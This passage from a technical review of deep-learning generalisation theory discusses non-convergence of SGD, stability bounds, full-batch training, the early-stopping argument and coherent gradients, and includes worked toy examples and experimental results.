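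In one of the networks, a ResNet-18, they also found noisy rotations when they plotted the position of the weights against their velocity. Velocity matters here because the optimiser used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The rotation speed differed between directions of different curvature. Two rotations form a closed path only if their speeds are in a ratio of whole numbers, such as 2 to 3, so speeds of 1 and √2 never bring the system back to its starting state. A real network has many unrelated speeds, so Kunin and colleagues expect a path that never repeats, which contradicts the claim about limit cycles.

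Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tracked the gradient of the full training loss while training a ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 300 epochs with a constant step size of 0.01. The loss made no clear progress after about epoch 50, but the gradient did not shrink towards zero. Smaller step sizes led to larger gradients. The same pattern appeared in Transformer-XL, a language model.

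A toy example in the same paper shows that gradient descent can keep moving forever without sampling noise. The loss is 100 sin *θ*₁ sin *θ*₂, whose largest curvature is 100, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for step sizes below 0.02. At a step size of 0.01 it settles at a point. At 0.04 it keeps jumping among a few points, although the average loss over time levels off. The accompanying theorem proves only that the average change in the training loss tends to zero, and has no implications for test loss.

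The gradient did go to zero when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The likely reason is interpolation, which brings the gradient of every example to zero, so no random batch moves the weights. In the one-weight model, this would happen if both true values were 2.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested this difference directly in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*. They trained a small and a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, with a fixed step size in each run and weights of fixed length. The small network could not fit all the training images. Its loss levelled off at higher values for larger step sizes, but at the smallest step sizes it had not levelled off by the end of training. The large network's loss also levelled off at moderate step sizes, but at low ones it kept falling towards an optimum.

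This makes it harder to explain generalisation by equilibrium. The puzzle is why networks that can fit even random labels generalise, and in these networks the noise can vanish. Large step sizes sustain the noise, but practitioners usually reduce the step size towards the end of training. The equilibrium explanation suits networks that are too small to memorise their data, where a small gap between training and test error is less surprising.

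Language models trained on very large data sets may belong to this second group. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, examined OpenCoder-1.5B, which was trained on two trillion tokens (pieces of text) at a constant step size. The loss on tokens determined by Python's grammar levelled off within the first 4% of training. Yet for each of 169 Python constructs, the set of neurons that responded most to it was still changing at the last checkpoint. Individual neurons often returned to a set they had left, but no earlier set returned in full, which a limit cycle would require.

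Wilam also compared how far the weights in one layer moved over stretches of 20,000 to 30,000 steps with how far a free random walk would move. The weights moved 0.65 times as far early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training. Their motion was still becoming more confined, so they do not seem to have reached a stationary distribution even after two trillion tokens.

### Generalisation bounds without convergence

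Even if the weights never settle, a theorist can still study averages over time. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, adapt algorithmic stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one training example changes. They compare two endless training runs whose training sets differ in one example. For each test example, they average the loss over each run, and they define β as the largest difference between the two averages for any test example. β can be small even if the weights of the two runs are far apart.

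For *n* training examples and a loss of at most *L*, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{long-run gap} \le \beta + 2(n\beta + L)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With *n* = 50,000, *L* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.024 if β = 1/*n*, but about 2.7, which is useless, if β = 1/√*n*. They also show that β is smaller when the loss approaches its long-run distribution faster.

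Their proof assumes that the long-run average loss does not depend on the initial weights. Four networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights supported this assumption. They reached different weights, but their test accuracies followed the same distribution. In another experiment, they replaced up to half of the labels with random ones and trained for 1,200 epochs. Test error and the estimated lower limit on β both rose with the share of random labels. However, a ResNet-18 trained with 50% random labels had a smaller generalisation gap than one trained with an intermediate share, even though it was a worse model, because it could no longer fit its training data well.

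This approach does not need a final solution to explain generalisation, but it still concerns runs of unlimited length. The bound does not cover a network trained for 20 epochs unless its losses have already reached their long-run averages.

### Training without sampling noise

Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, so we can use it to test directly whether good generalisation depends on that noise. In Chaudhari and Soatto's theory, the preference for spread-out solutions disappears along with the noise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 images in every step. From the third row of the table onwards, each row adds a change to the one above.

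| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, standard settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Limit on the length of the gradient (clipping) | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Most of the initial 20-point deficit came from poor optimisation. Full-batch training was prone to sudden spikes in loss, and it took only one step per epoch while SGD took 390. With clipping, it reached about the same training loss as SGD, and the accuracy gap shrank to about two points. Adding a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient on each fixed block of images closed that gap (last row). Theorists had shown that SGD with a finite step size approximately minimises the training loss plus this penalty.

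These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made a fixed data set with ten altered versions of each image. Full-batch training then involved no randomness after the starting weights were chosen. It reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. They did not measure the generalisation gap, and they tested only image networks on CIFAR-10. But one counterexample is enough to show that sampling noise is not necessary for good generalisation.

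SGD's noise can still help. Geiping and colleagues describe it as an intermediate factor whose useful effect can be reproduced in other ways. When they added the penalty to SGD, accuracy barely changed, at 95.81%, which is what we would expect if SGD already provided most of the benefit. They also cite theoretical work that constructs convex problems on which SGD generalises far better than full-batch gradient descent.

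Other work gives noise a larger role. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) argues that data-dependent noise is essential for SGD to escape minima that generalise poorly. It treats each batch as a small resample of the training set, so the variation between batches indicates how much the result would change with different data.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the penalty in the full-batch experiment discourages differences between the batch gradients, and those differences are also what make SGD noisy. The penalty has this effect because the average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. The differences can affect every step of training, whether or not the weights ever reach a stationary distribution.

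## The argument from early stopping, step by step

If a network generalises well before its weights converge or enter a limit cycle, the solution they would eventually have reached cannot be the reason. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) argues that because early stopping typically gives a small generalisation gap, the nature of the solutions that gradient descent finds "cannot be solely responsible for generalization". Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) repeat the argument in a footnote, but say that early stopping typically gives a *smaller* gap and that the nature of the solutions "cannot be the ultimate explanation for generalization". Both papers give stationary points and the limit cycles of SGD as examples of such solutions.

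Both changes affect what the argument has to prove. A stopped network can have a small generalisation gap that is no smaller than the converged network's. Saying that the final solution is not "solely responsible" allows it to be one cause among several, whereas saying that it is not the "ultimate explanation" suggests that something more basic explains generalisation even in networks trained to convergence.

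### Premises and conclusion

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A network stopped early typically has a small gap.
2. Such a network has not reached a stationary point or a limit cycle, so being at one cannot explain its small gap.
3. Whatever explains the small gap of stopped networks should also explain the small gap of converged ones.
4. So the nature of the converged solution is not the ultimate explanation of generalisation.

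The conclusion depends on requiring one explanation for both stopped and converged networks, although neither paper states this requirement as part of the argument. Without it, the argument shows only that stopped networks need some other explanation.

For a given training set and source of data, the weights alone determine the generalisation gap. Two runs that end with identical weights have identical gaps, even if one took ten epochs and the other a thousand, so the path can affect the gap only by affecting which weights training ends with. The dispute is over why those weights have a small gap, and whether the reason is a property they acquire at convergence or something that happened in the steps that led to them.

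A stopped network also lacks only the properties that weights acquire at the end of training. Curvature below 2/η does not require convergence, so the curve-fitting theorem for flat solutions also covers networks stopped early. A small distance from the starting weights does not require convergence either. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measure capacity by how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. This distance is zero before training, so the measure avoids Chatterjee and Zielinski's objection to explanations from small norms, which is that an untrained network has no gap however large its weights are. Nagarajan and Kolter give evidence that SGD keeps the distance small, but leave open how and why it does so and whether this is enough to explain generalisation. Chatterjee and Zielinski also object that such distances typically grow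 with the size of the training set, so bounds based on them tend to predict a larger gap when there are more data. This objection still applies.

The argument therefore shows at most that convergence is not *necessary* for a small generalisation gap. A property of the converged solution may still be *sufficient* for one. For example, the least-norm solution in linear regression has a proven guarantee, which stopped models with small gaps do not weaken. Showing that a property is not sufficient requires models that have it and still generalise badly, such as the nearly flat, overfitted networks that Qiao and Wang constructed for logistic loss.

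*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test of whether a preference of SGD is enough to explain generalisation. Suppose someone claims that SGD generalises because it prefers models with a low score *r*, such as a small squared norm. Consider every model whose training loss and score are no higher than those of the model SGD found. If the preference for a low *r* explains the result, all of these models should generalise, and no further facts about the problem should be needed to show it. In linear regression, with *r* the squared norm, the only such model is the least-norm solution.

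Dauber and colleagues then construct a learning problem with a convex loss on which every possible score fails this test. With probability at least one in ten, the collection is so varied that picking from it could lead to overfitting on some convex problem. SGD still learns their problem. A standard theorem, whose proof follows the individual steps, guarantees that after *T* examples SGD's expected test loss exceeds the best possible by at most *Bρ*/√*T*, where *B* is the radius of the region in which the weights may move and *ρ* is the largest gradient length. With *B* = *ρ* = 1 and 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 0.01. This supports the claim that the preferred solution is not "solely responsible", without relying on early stopping. However, it is a worst-case result. Dauber and colleagues designed the problem for this purpose, and the amount of overfitting they prove possible is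 a very small constant.

### Zero steps, zero gap

Chatterjee and Zielinski support their footnote with the extreme case in which gradient descent takes no steps. The generalisation gap is then zero on average, because the random starting weights do not depend on the training examples, and so for this model those examples are no different from fresh ones. For any particular training set, the training and test losses still differ slightly by chance.

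An untrained network can have a gap of zero without reaching any final solution, because it does equally badly on training examples and new ones. A theory of generalisation needs to explain a small gap together with a low training loss, so the argument has to rest on networks that were stopped after they had learned something.

Chatterjee and Zielinski use the same extreme case to criticise a rival path explanation. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses algorithmic stability to bound the generalisation gap, and the bound shrinks as SGD takes fewer steps. Chatterjee and Zielinski write that the logical conclusion of the title is "Train in no time, generalize perfectly!" They object that the bound ignores the content of the data. In practice, networks train for long enough to memorise random labels, so a bound that is the same for real and random labels must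 then allow a large gap.

This criticism also limits their own argument. Some networks that are stopped early have a small generalisation gap only because they have had no time to memorise anything. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept this when they present their preferred explanation, coherence, which is the agreement between the gradients of different examples. They write that a small gap does not imply coherence, because it can also come from having many training examples or from training for a short time.

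The case for early stopping looks different when judged by test error instead of the generalisation gap. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 1,400 were automobiles randomly labelled as cats or dogs. They measured test error on new cats and dogs over 1,500 epochs. In small or shallow networks, the test error eventually rose as the network memorised the automobiles. In large, deep convolutional networks, it was lowest after the network had fitted every random label, so early stopping brought no visible benefit. They also proved that, for some settings of a simpler model, the best test error comes only at convergence.

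In the same experiment, the stopped network can have the smaller gap even though the converged one is better at telling cats from dogs. Suppose we also tested the networks on new automobiles with random labels, so that the test data had the same mixture as the training data. A network that had fitted every training label would make no training errors, but it would get about half of the new automobiles wrong. Automobiles make up 20% of the data, so its gap in error rate would be at least about ten percentage points. A network stopped before it had memorised any automobiles would make about as many mistakes on the training automobiles as on the new ones, so they would add almost nothing to its gap.

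### One explanation or two

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue separately for requiring a common explanation, in a list of criteria that a theory of generalisation should meet. Criterion C5 is a "uniform explanation of early stopping and training to convergence". The theory should explain why early stopping works, and ideally the same explanation should cover both the perfect generalisation of an untrained network and the good generalisation of a network at the end of training. They reject explanations from flat minima by this standard, because such a theory has to explain the start of training by the independence of the random weights from the data, and the end by gradient descent's preference for flat regions.

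The best reason to accept C5 is that training is gradual. The weights after 10,000 steps and after 10,001 steps are almost the same, and so are their generalisation gaps. A theory that explains untrained networks one way and converged networks another must also account for the networks in between, which include most of those stopped early.

But nothing rules out two correct explanations, and Chatterjee and Zielinski relax a similar demand elsewhere. They consider asking for one explanation that covers both small and overparameterised models, but decide that this may be too much to ask because of double descent, the finding that test error can rise and then fall again as models grow. If evidence can justify different explanations for different model sizes, it can also justify different explanations for different points in training.

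Chatterjee and Zielinski also concede in C5 that "early stopping is not essential to good generalization", which is partly why they want a uniform explanation. Their evidence is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with plain SGD, a constant step size and no explicit regularisation. It reached zero training loss and nearly perfect training accuracy, and it still generalised to the test images. The same network also memorised a version of ImageNet in which random noise replaced the images, and then it did not generalise. Generalisation at convergence is therefore a real phenomenon for end-point explanations to address, and early stopping cannot account for it.

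Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, show how an explanation from the path and an explanation from the end can both be right. They start from a known theorem,

$$|\text{average gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2\, I(W;S)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *R* measures how widely the loss varies. *I*(*W*;*S*) is the mutual information between the weights *W* and the training set *S*, which is how much one could learn about the training set by looking at the weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, *R* is at most ½, so with 50,000 examples and 1,000 units of information the average gap is at most 0.1. Untrained weights hold no information about the training set, so the bound is then zero. The same quantity therefore applies to untrained, stopped and converged networks, as C5 requires.

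Wang and Mao estimate how much the weights depend on the data either by adding up the information the weights can gain at each step or by using the long-run distribution of the weights. They regard neither method as better in every case. The long-run estimate avoids a long sum over steps and can be tighter when the long-run distribution is known accurately. The stepwise estimate does not need that distribution or the approximations behind it. Neither explains why the weights should depend less on the particular training examples when the data are real than when they are random.

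Path-based measures do not always do better. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier bound by Wang and Mao, which has a path term based on the variance of the updates and a separate term for flatness. When Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with smaller and smaller batches, the measured generalisation gap fell but the bound rose. The flatness term partly followed the gap, but the path term did not. They then derived a bound from the curvature at the final weights and how much those weights vary between independent runs, and this bound followed the gap well. The final weights are those at which training stops, so the bound does not require convergence.

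In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) argue for considering the training path and the architecture "rather than focusing solely on the final learned model". In their analysis of gradient descent with weight decay, good generalisation requires the weights to enter a region near the global minima of the training loss and stay there long enough.

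### The gap on a toy data set

The remaining premise is that stopping early typically gives a small gap, or a smaller one. We can check this exactly on Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy data. The "real" set, which illustrated the least-norm solution earlier, has four private features and one common feature. A fifth example, with its own private feature and the same common feature, serves as the test. The "random" set is the same except that the common feature is always 0.

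Let *s* be the fraction of each label that the model has fitted, so that its prediction on every training example is *s*. Training starts at *s* = 0, with all the weights at zero, and approaches *s* = 1. On the real set, all four training examples have the same error, 1 − *s*, at every moment. Only one example in four pushes on a given private weight, but all four push on the common weight, which therefore moves four times as fast. A training prediction is the sum of one private weight and the common weight, so the private weight is 0.2*s* and the common weight is 0.8*s*. The private feature of the test example has a weight of zero, because no training example has that feature. The model therefore predicts 0.8*s* for the test example, and the gap in squared loss is

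$$\tfrac12(1-0.8s)^2-\tfrac12(1-s)^2 = 0.2s-0.18s^2$$

On the random set, the private weights do all the fitting, and each equals *s*. The prediction for the test example stays at 0, so the gap is

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-s)^2 = s-\tfrac12 s^2$$

| Fraction fitted, *s* | Training loss (both sets) | Test loss, real set | Gap, real set | Gap, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
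| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.423 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.039 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.055 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

On the random set, the gap grows throughout training, as the premise would suggest. On the real set, it peaks at 0.056 when *s* = 5/9 (about 0.56), where its slope, 0.2 − 0.36*s*, is zero, and then falls to 0.02 at convergence. The gap equals 0.02 when 9*s*² − 10*s* + 1 = 0, which gives *s* = 1/9 and *s* = 1, so the gap is larger than its final value everywhere between these two points. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes *s* from 0 to 0.125, which is already past 1/9, so only the untrained model has a smaller gap than the converged model. The test loss falls throughout training, so the converged model also has the lowest test loss.

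This contradicts the 2022 premise for this data set, because stopping early does not give a smaller gap. The 2020 premise still holds, because the gap on the real set peaks at 0.056, compared with 0.40 on the random set at the same value of *s*.

The toy data do not favour a path explanation over an end-point one. At every moment, the weights on the real set are exactly *s* times the least-norm solution, so the common weight is four times each private weight in both stopped and converged models. The end-point explanation therefore extends to early stopping here, although in general the proportions between the weights change during training. Chatterjee and Zielinski give a variation that separates the two explanations. If each step uses the median of the four gradients for each weight instead of their average, the private weights never move, because three of the four gradients for each of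 them are zero. The common weight alone fits the data, and the gap is zero at every value of *s*. The squared norm at the end is 1, compared with 0.8 for the least-norm solution, so the better model has the larger norm.

The gap on the real set shrinks late in training even though the model depends more and more on individual examples. The formula for the gap can also be written as

$$0.2s\times(1-0.9s)$$

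where 0.2*s* is the difference between the training and test predictions and 1 − 0.9*s* is the average of the two errors. The difference between the predictions keeps growing, from 0 to 0.2, as the private weights grow. But the average error falls from 1 to 0.1, and under squared loss the same difference between two predictions matters less when both are close to the right answer.

Chatterjee and Zielinski predicted that with a small enough step size the generalisation gap "cannot decrease" during training, because more steps can only make the model less stable. They added that a violation in a practical setting would point to an interesting limitation of the theory. Their toy set shows the error in this reasoning, though it is not a practical setting. Stability only puts an upper limit on the gap, so the gap can fall while the limit rises.

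In this family of data sets, the gap also peaks before convergence whenever the common feature is not zero. If its value is 0.5 instead of 1, the gap peaks at 0.167 when *s* = 2/3 and ends at 0.125. With a weaker feature, the peak comes later and a smaller share of it disappears by the end of training (25% for a value of 0.5, compared with 64% for a value of 1). In real networks the gap more often grows, perhaps because real training sets usually also contain mislabelled or unusual examples, which networks tend to fit late. But the gap of a real network also shrinks in some measured cases. The premise needs the word "typically" because whether a stopped network has a smaller gap than a converged one depends on the data and the loss function.

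## Explanations from the training path: gradients that agree, and algorithmic stability

An explanation based on the training path has to show why the steps that fit the training examples also improve predictions on new ones. Algorithmic stability, which means that no single training example has much effect on the model, offers a way to do this without knowing where training will end.

### Two runs that differ in one example

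Suppose two models train on the same data set, except that the second model's copy has a fresh example in place of the example *z*. Only the first model has seen *z*, so the difference between their losses on *z* is a difference between a training loss and a test loss. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if this difference is at most ε on average, for every such pair of data sets and every example. The average generalisation gap is then also at most ε.

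*Train faster, generalize better* bounds ε for SGD by following both runs step by step. They start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order, one per step. With *n* training examples, a given step uses the example that differs with probability 1/*n*. On every other step the runs use the same example, and if the loss is convex and the step size small enough, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With the one-weight loss ½(*w* − *y*)², it multiplies the distance between them by 1 − η. When the runs reach the example that differs, each set of weights moves by at most η*L*, where *L* is the greatest possible length of one example's gradient. The distance then grows by at most 2η*L*, which averages out at 2η*L*/*n* per step. Since a distance *d* between the weights changes the loss on any example by at most *Ld*, after *T* steps

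$$\text{average gap} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

With *L* = 1, 50,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 2 after a hundred.

If the loss on every example also has curvature of at least γ in every direction, the shared steps bring the two runs closer together. The bound becomes 2*L*²/(γ*n*) for any number of steps, so a converged model has the same guarantee as one stopped early.

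For neural networks the loss is not convex, and a shared step can push the two runs apart, multiplying their distance by up to 1 + ηβ, where β is the largest curvature. The proof then relies on the time before the runs separate. They are identical until they first draw the example that differs, and the chance that this happens within the first *t*₀ steps is at most *t*₀/*n*. If the step sizes shrink at least as fast as *c*/*t*, the steps are already small when the runs separate. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with κ standing for β*c*, this gives

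$$\epsilon \le \frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa\,(n-1)}\left(2cL^2\,T^{\kappa}\right)^{1/(\kappa+1)}$$

With 50,000 examples, a hundred epochs and *L* = *c* = 1, the bound is 0.13 if β = 1 and about 29 if β = 10. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) restates both bounds with the same condition on the step sizes, which rules out a constant step size in the non-convex case.

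Hardt, Recht and Singer also measured the separation directly by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the bounds are pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap tended to rise together, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap.

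Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so two runs on training sets that differ in one example separate from the first step. Hardt, Recht and Singer could not prove any reasonable stability for it in the non-convex case. Yet the full-batch networks of Geiping and colleagues classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD, so drawing each example only rarely cannot be essential to good generalisation.

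### Why a bound needs to depend on the data

Neither bound depends on the labels. *L* and β are worst cases over all examples and weights, and the other quantities are the size of the training set and the number and size of the steps. Chatterjee chose a network and a training schedule that could fit the MNIST digits perfectly with either true or random labels. A bound that doesn't depend on the data has the same value in both cases. With random labels, the network makes no training errors but gets about 90% of new examples wrong, so a valid bound on the gap in error rate must be at least about 0.9 in both cases. Chatterjee concludes that such bounds "must be vacuous".

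The number of steps partly reflects the data, since networks fit true labels in fewer steps than random ones, but Zhang and colleagues found that random labels took only a small constant factor longer. If that factor were three, a bound proportional to the number of steps would still be at least 0.3 for true labels, about twice their Inception network's gap of 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

Stability bounds can take the data into account through the training loss. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, studied full-batch gradient descent on wide networks with logistic loss. If the network can fit the data without moving far from its starting weights, then on average over training sets

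$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2.2}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\text{training loss at step } t)$$

Suppose there are 12,000 examples and the loss at step *t* is 0.69/(1 + *t*/100), where 0.69 is the loss from guessing. After 10,000 steps the losses add up to about 318 and the bound is 0.058. If the loss stays at 0.69 for 1,000 steps before it starts to fall, the bound is about 0.18. The guarantee is therefore weaker for data that are slow to fit, such as randomly labelled data.

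On a binary classification task with 12,000 FashionMNIST images, the bound followed the measured gap closely. Taheri and colleagues could not check whether their networks were wide enough for the theorem, and they estimated the averages from single runs, so they treat the curves as approximations rather than verified bounds. They did not test random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) also bounds generalisation error, but it replaces the worst-case sensitivity to one example with quantities measured along the training path, such as how far the gradients deviate from their expected values.

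### Directions that many examples share

The training-loss bound links a small generalisation gap to a fast fall in training loss, but does not explain why the loss falls faster on real data. The theory of coherent gradients, which Chatterjee proposed and developed with Zielinski, attributes both the fast fall and the small gap to agreement between the gradients of different examples.

Suppose the gradients of two training examples, *a* and *b*, each have two parts of equal length, one shared by both examples and one private to that example. Gradient descent adds the two gradients, so the weights move twice as far in the shared direction as in either private direction. If *b* were a test example instead, the gradient of *a* would still move the weights in the shared direction, which would lower the loss on *b*, but nothing would move them in *b*'s private direction.

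Chatterjee extends this to all of training by induction. The starting weights do not depend on the training examples, so the model is perfectly stable at first. A step in a direction that many examples support leaves it nearly as stable, because removing one example would hardly change that step. A step that depends on one or a few examples makes the model less stable. Which examples count as similar also changes during training, because the gradients depend on the current weights.

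To measure the agreement, Chatterjee and Zielinski compare two ways of reducing the loss. A small step of size η along the average gradient *g* lowers the average loss by about η‖*g*‖². If every example could instead have its own copy of the weights and follow its own gradient *g_i*, the average loss would fall by η times the mean of ‖*g_i*‖². The ratio is the coherence

$$\alpha = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|g_i\|^2}$$

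α is 1 if all *m* gradients are identical and 1/*m* if they have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The product *m*α is easier to interpret, because it is roughly how many examples, itself included, a typical example helps in one step. It is 1 when each example helps only itself and *m* when each helps all of them. It is 0 at a stationary point where the gradients cancel, as in the one-weight model at *w* = 2.

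We can calculate *m*α by hand for the toy data sets of the previous section. On the real set, every example's gradient is a multiple of a vector with a 1 for its private feature and a 1 for the common feature, so its squared length is 2 in those units. The average gradient has ¼ in each of the four private directions and 1 in the common one, so its squared length is 4/16 + 1 = 1.25. This gives α = 1.25/2 = 0.625 and *m*α = 2.5, which is 1 for an example's effect on itself plus ½ for its effect on each of the other three. On the random set, each example's gradient has squared length 1 and the average gradient has squared length 0.25, so *m*α = 1.

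Depth can enlarge the difference. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight in the toy model with a product of two weights, *u* and *w*, all starting at 0.01. The gradient for *u* is proportional to *w*, and the gradient for *w* is proportional to *u*, so a weight grows faster the larger it already is. With very small steps, the weights for the common feature grow four times as fast in percentage terms as the private ones. When the common weights have grown about a hundredfold, to nearly 1, the private weights have grown only about threefold, to 0.03. The products are then about 0.999 and 0.001, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the model without depth, and the generalisation gap nearly vanishes.

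### The bound from coherence

Coherence enters a stability bound through the one kind of step that starts to separate the two runs. When they reach the example that differs, the distance between them grows in proportion to the difference between two examples' gradients. For two random examples, the mean squared length of this difference is 2(1 − α) times the mean squared length of a single gradient. If the gradients agree perfectly, swapping one example for another has no effect. Chatterjee and Zielinski follow the same two-run method as Hardt, Recht and Singer and obtain, with *L* and β again limiting the gradients and the curvature,

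$$|\text{average gap}| \le \frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta)\right]\sqrt{2\,(1-\alpha(w_{t-1}))}$$

The bound grows with the number of steps and shrinks as the number of examples *m* or the coherence increases. Coherence matters most early in training, because the product in square brackets multiplies any early separation by all the later stretching. With ηβ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the first term is multiplied by about 12,500 and the last by 1. The bound holds for any batch size, including the full batch.

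Chatterjee and Zielinski call their own bound "extremely loose" and useful only qualitatively. It is loose partly because it uses worst-case constants and partly because coherence changes it substantially only when α is close to 1. In their experiments, α was far smaller. If *m*α is 40 in a sample of 50,000, then α is 0.0008, which lowers the square root by about 0.04% compared with α = 0. Although the bound formally depends on the data, at these values it is almost the same for real data as for random data, so it does not yet avoid the objection they raise against earlier stability bounds. For now, the evidence for coherence comes from experiments, though they suggest that measuring coherence layer by layer might lead to a tighter bound.

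### Label noise on MNIST

Chatterjee first reduced the similarity between examples by corrupting labels. The network had one hidden layer of 2,048 units and trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps, with plain SGD and no explicit regularisation. Chatterjee made five versions of the data by randomly permuting the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the digits. (A random label is right about one time in ten, so the 25% version has about 77.5% correct labels.)

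The network fitted all five versions perfectly, but took longer when there was more noise. Within each partly noisy version, it learned the correctly labelled digits before the mislabelled ones. With 25% and 50% noise, the correctly labelled digits contributed most of the fall in loss at first, and the mislabelled ones contributed most of it later. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee shuffled which digits counted as mislabelled. The evidence from the gradients was weaker with 75% noise, and Chatterjee calls it "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

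The order of learning fits the theory, but it also fits any account in which networks learn simple patterns first, because such an account would also predict that they learn consistent labels before random ones.

Chatterjee and Zielinski later tested that alternative on ImageNet, using 500,000 training images that a ResNet-50 reliably learned early and another 500,000 that it learned late. The early images had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap. When the network was trained on a single image, it needed about as many steps for an early image as for a late one, so the early images were not easier in isolation. A network trained only on the late images classified just 17% of new early-type images correctly, compared with 71% for one trained on the early images. This counts against the idea that early images are simply those far from the class boundaries, because boundaries learned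 from the harder, late images should then have worked for them too.

### Coherence on real and random images

For the main measurement, Chatterjee and Zielinski used samples of 50,000 examples to track coherence during the training of the two ResNet-50 networks from the previous section. One network learned ImageNet, and the other only memorised random noise.

On the real images, *m*α started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs and returned to about 1 by the end. It stayed around 20 while most of the learning took place. On the random images it usually stayed below 5 and also ended near 1. These figures exclude the first few steps, when coherence can be high even on random data because all the examples push the badly scaled starting weights the same way. Because the rise and fall occur on both kinds of data, Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the shape of the curve to optimisation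 and connect only its height to the difference in generalisation.

AlexNet, an older image network, gave a result that is awkward for this explanation, because its *m*α also peaked at 40 on random images that it had only memorised, as high as the ResNet-50's peak on real ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that AlexNet's peak on real images was more than twice as high, and that its peak on random images came much later, when coherence has less weight in the bound. When they measured each layer separately, *m*α in the first layer was about 1 on random images and much higher on real ones, while the last layers were highly coherent on both.

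Their explanation is that the first layer memorised the random images one by one, after which the later layers could treat them all alike. A two-layer toy network behaves this way. On the random toy set, its first layer has an *m*α of 1 and its second has 4, the maximum for four examples, so the average over the whole network is well above 1 even though the network has only memorised.

This is a plausible explanation of the AlexNet result, but it was proposed after the measurement and weakens the case for coherence as a predictor. A single coherence value for the whole network cannot be used to distinguish generalisation from memorisation across architectures, and there is no rule for choosing in advance which layer to examine. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the measure "a blunt instrument" and list finding a better one as an open problem.

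### Suppressing the weak directions

If directions that few examples support cause overfitting, removing them should reduce it. This is a stronger test than measuring coherence, because it changes the supposed cause. Chatterjee ran it by modifying SGD to clip extreme gradients. For every weight at every step, the method limited the few highest and lowest of the 100 gradients in the batch, so that no single example could push a weight far. On the noisy versions of MNIST, once the method clipped at least the two most extreme values at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels, so the network had largely lost its ability to memorise. With heavy clipping, however, both training and test accuracy eventually peaked and then fell.

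Clipping needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation on ImageNet. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore split each batch into three groups of 256 images, computed each group's average gradient, and updated each weight using the median of its three values. The control run used the average of the three values, which is ordinary SGD. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and measured the gap in accuracy.

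| Training images | Gap with the average (points) | Gap with the median (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 47.15 | 43.34 |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 | 25.90 |

On the half-noise set, the network trained with the median learned the real images but not the noise, while the one trained with ordinary SGD learned both. On pure noise, the median kept the network from learning anything.

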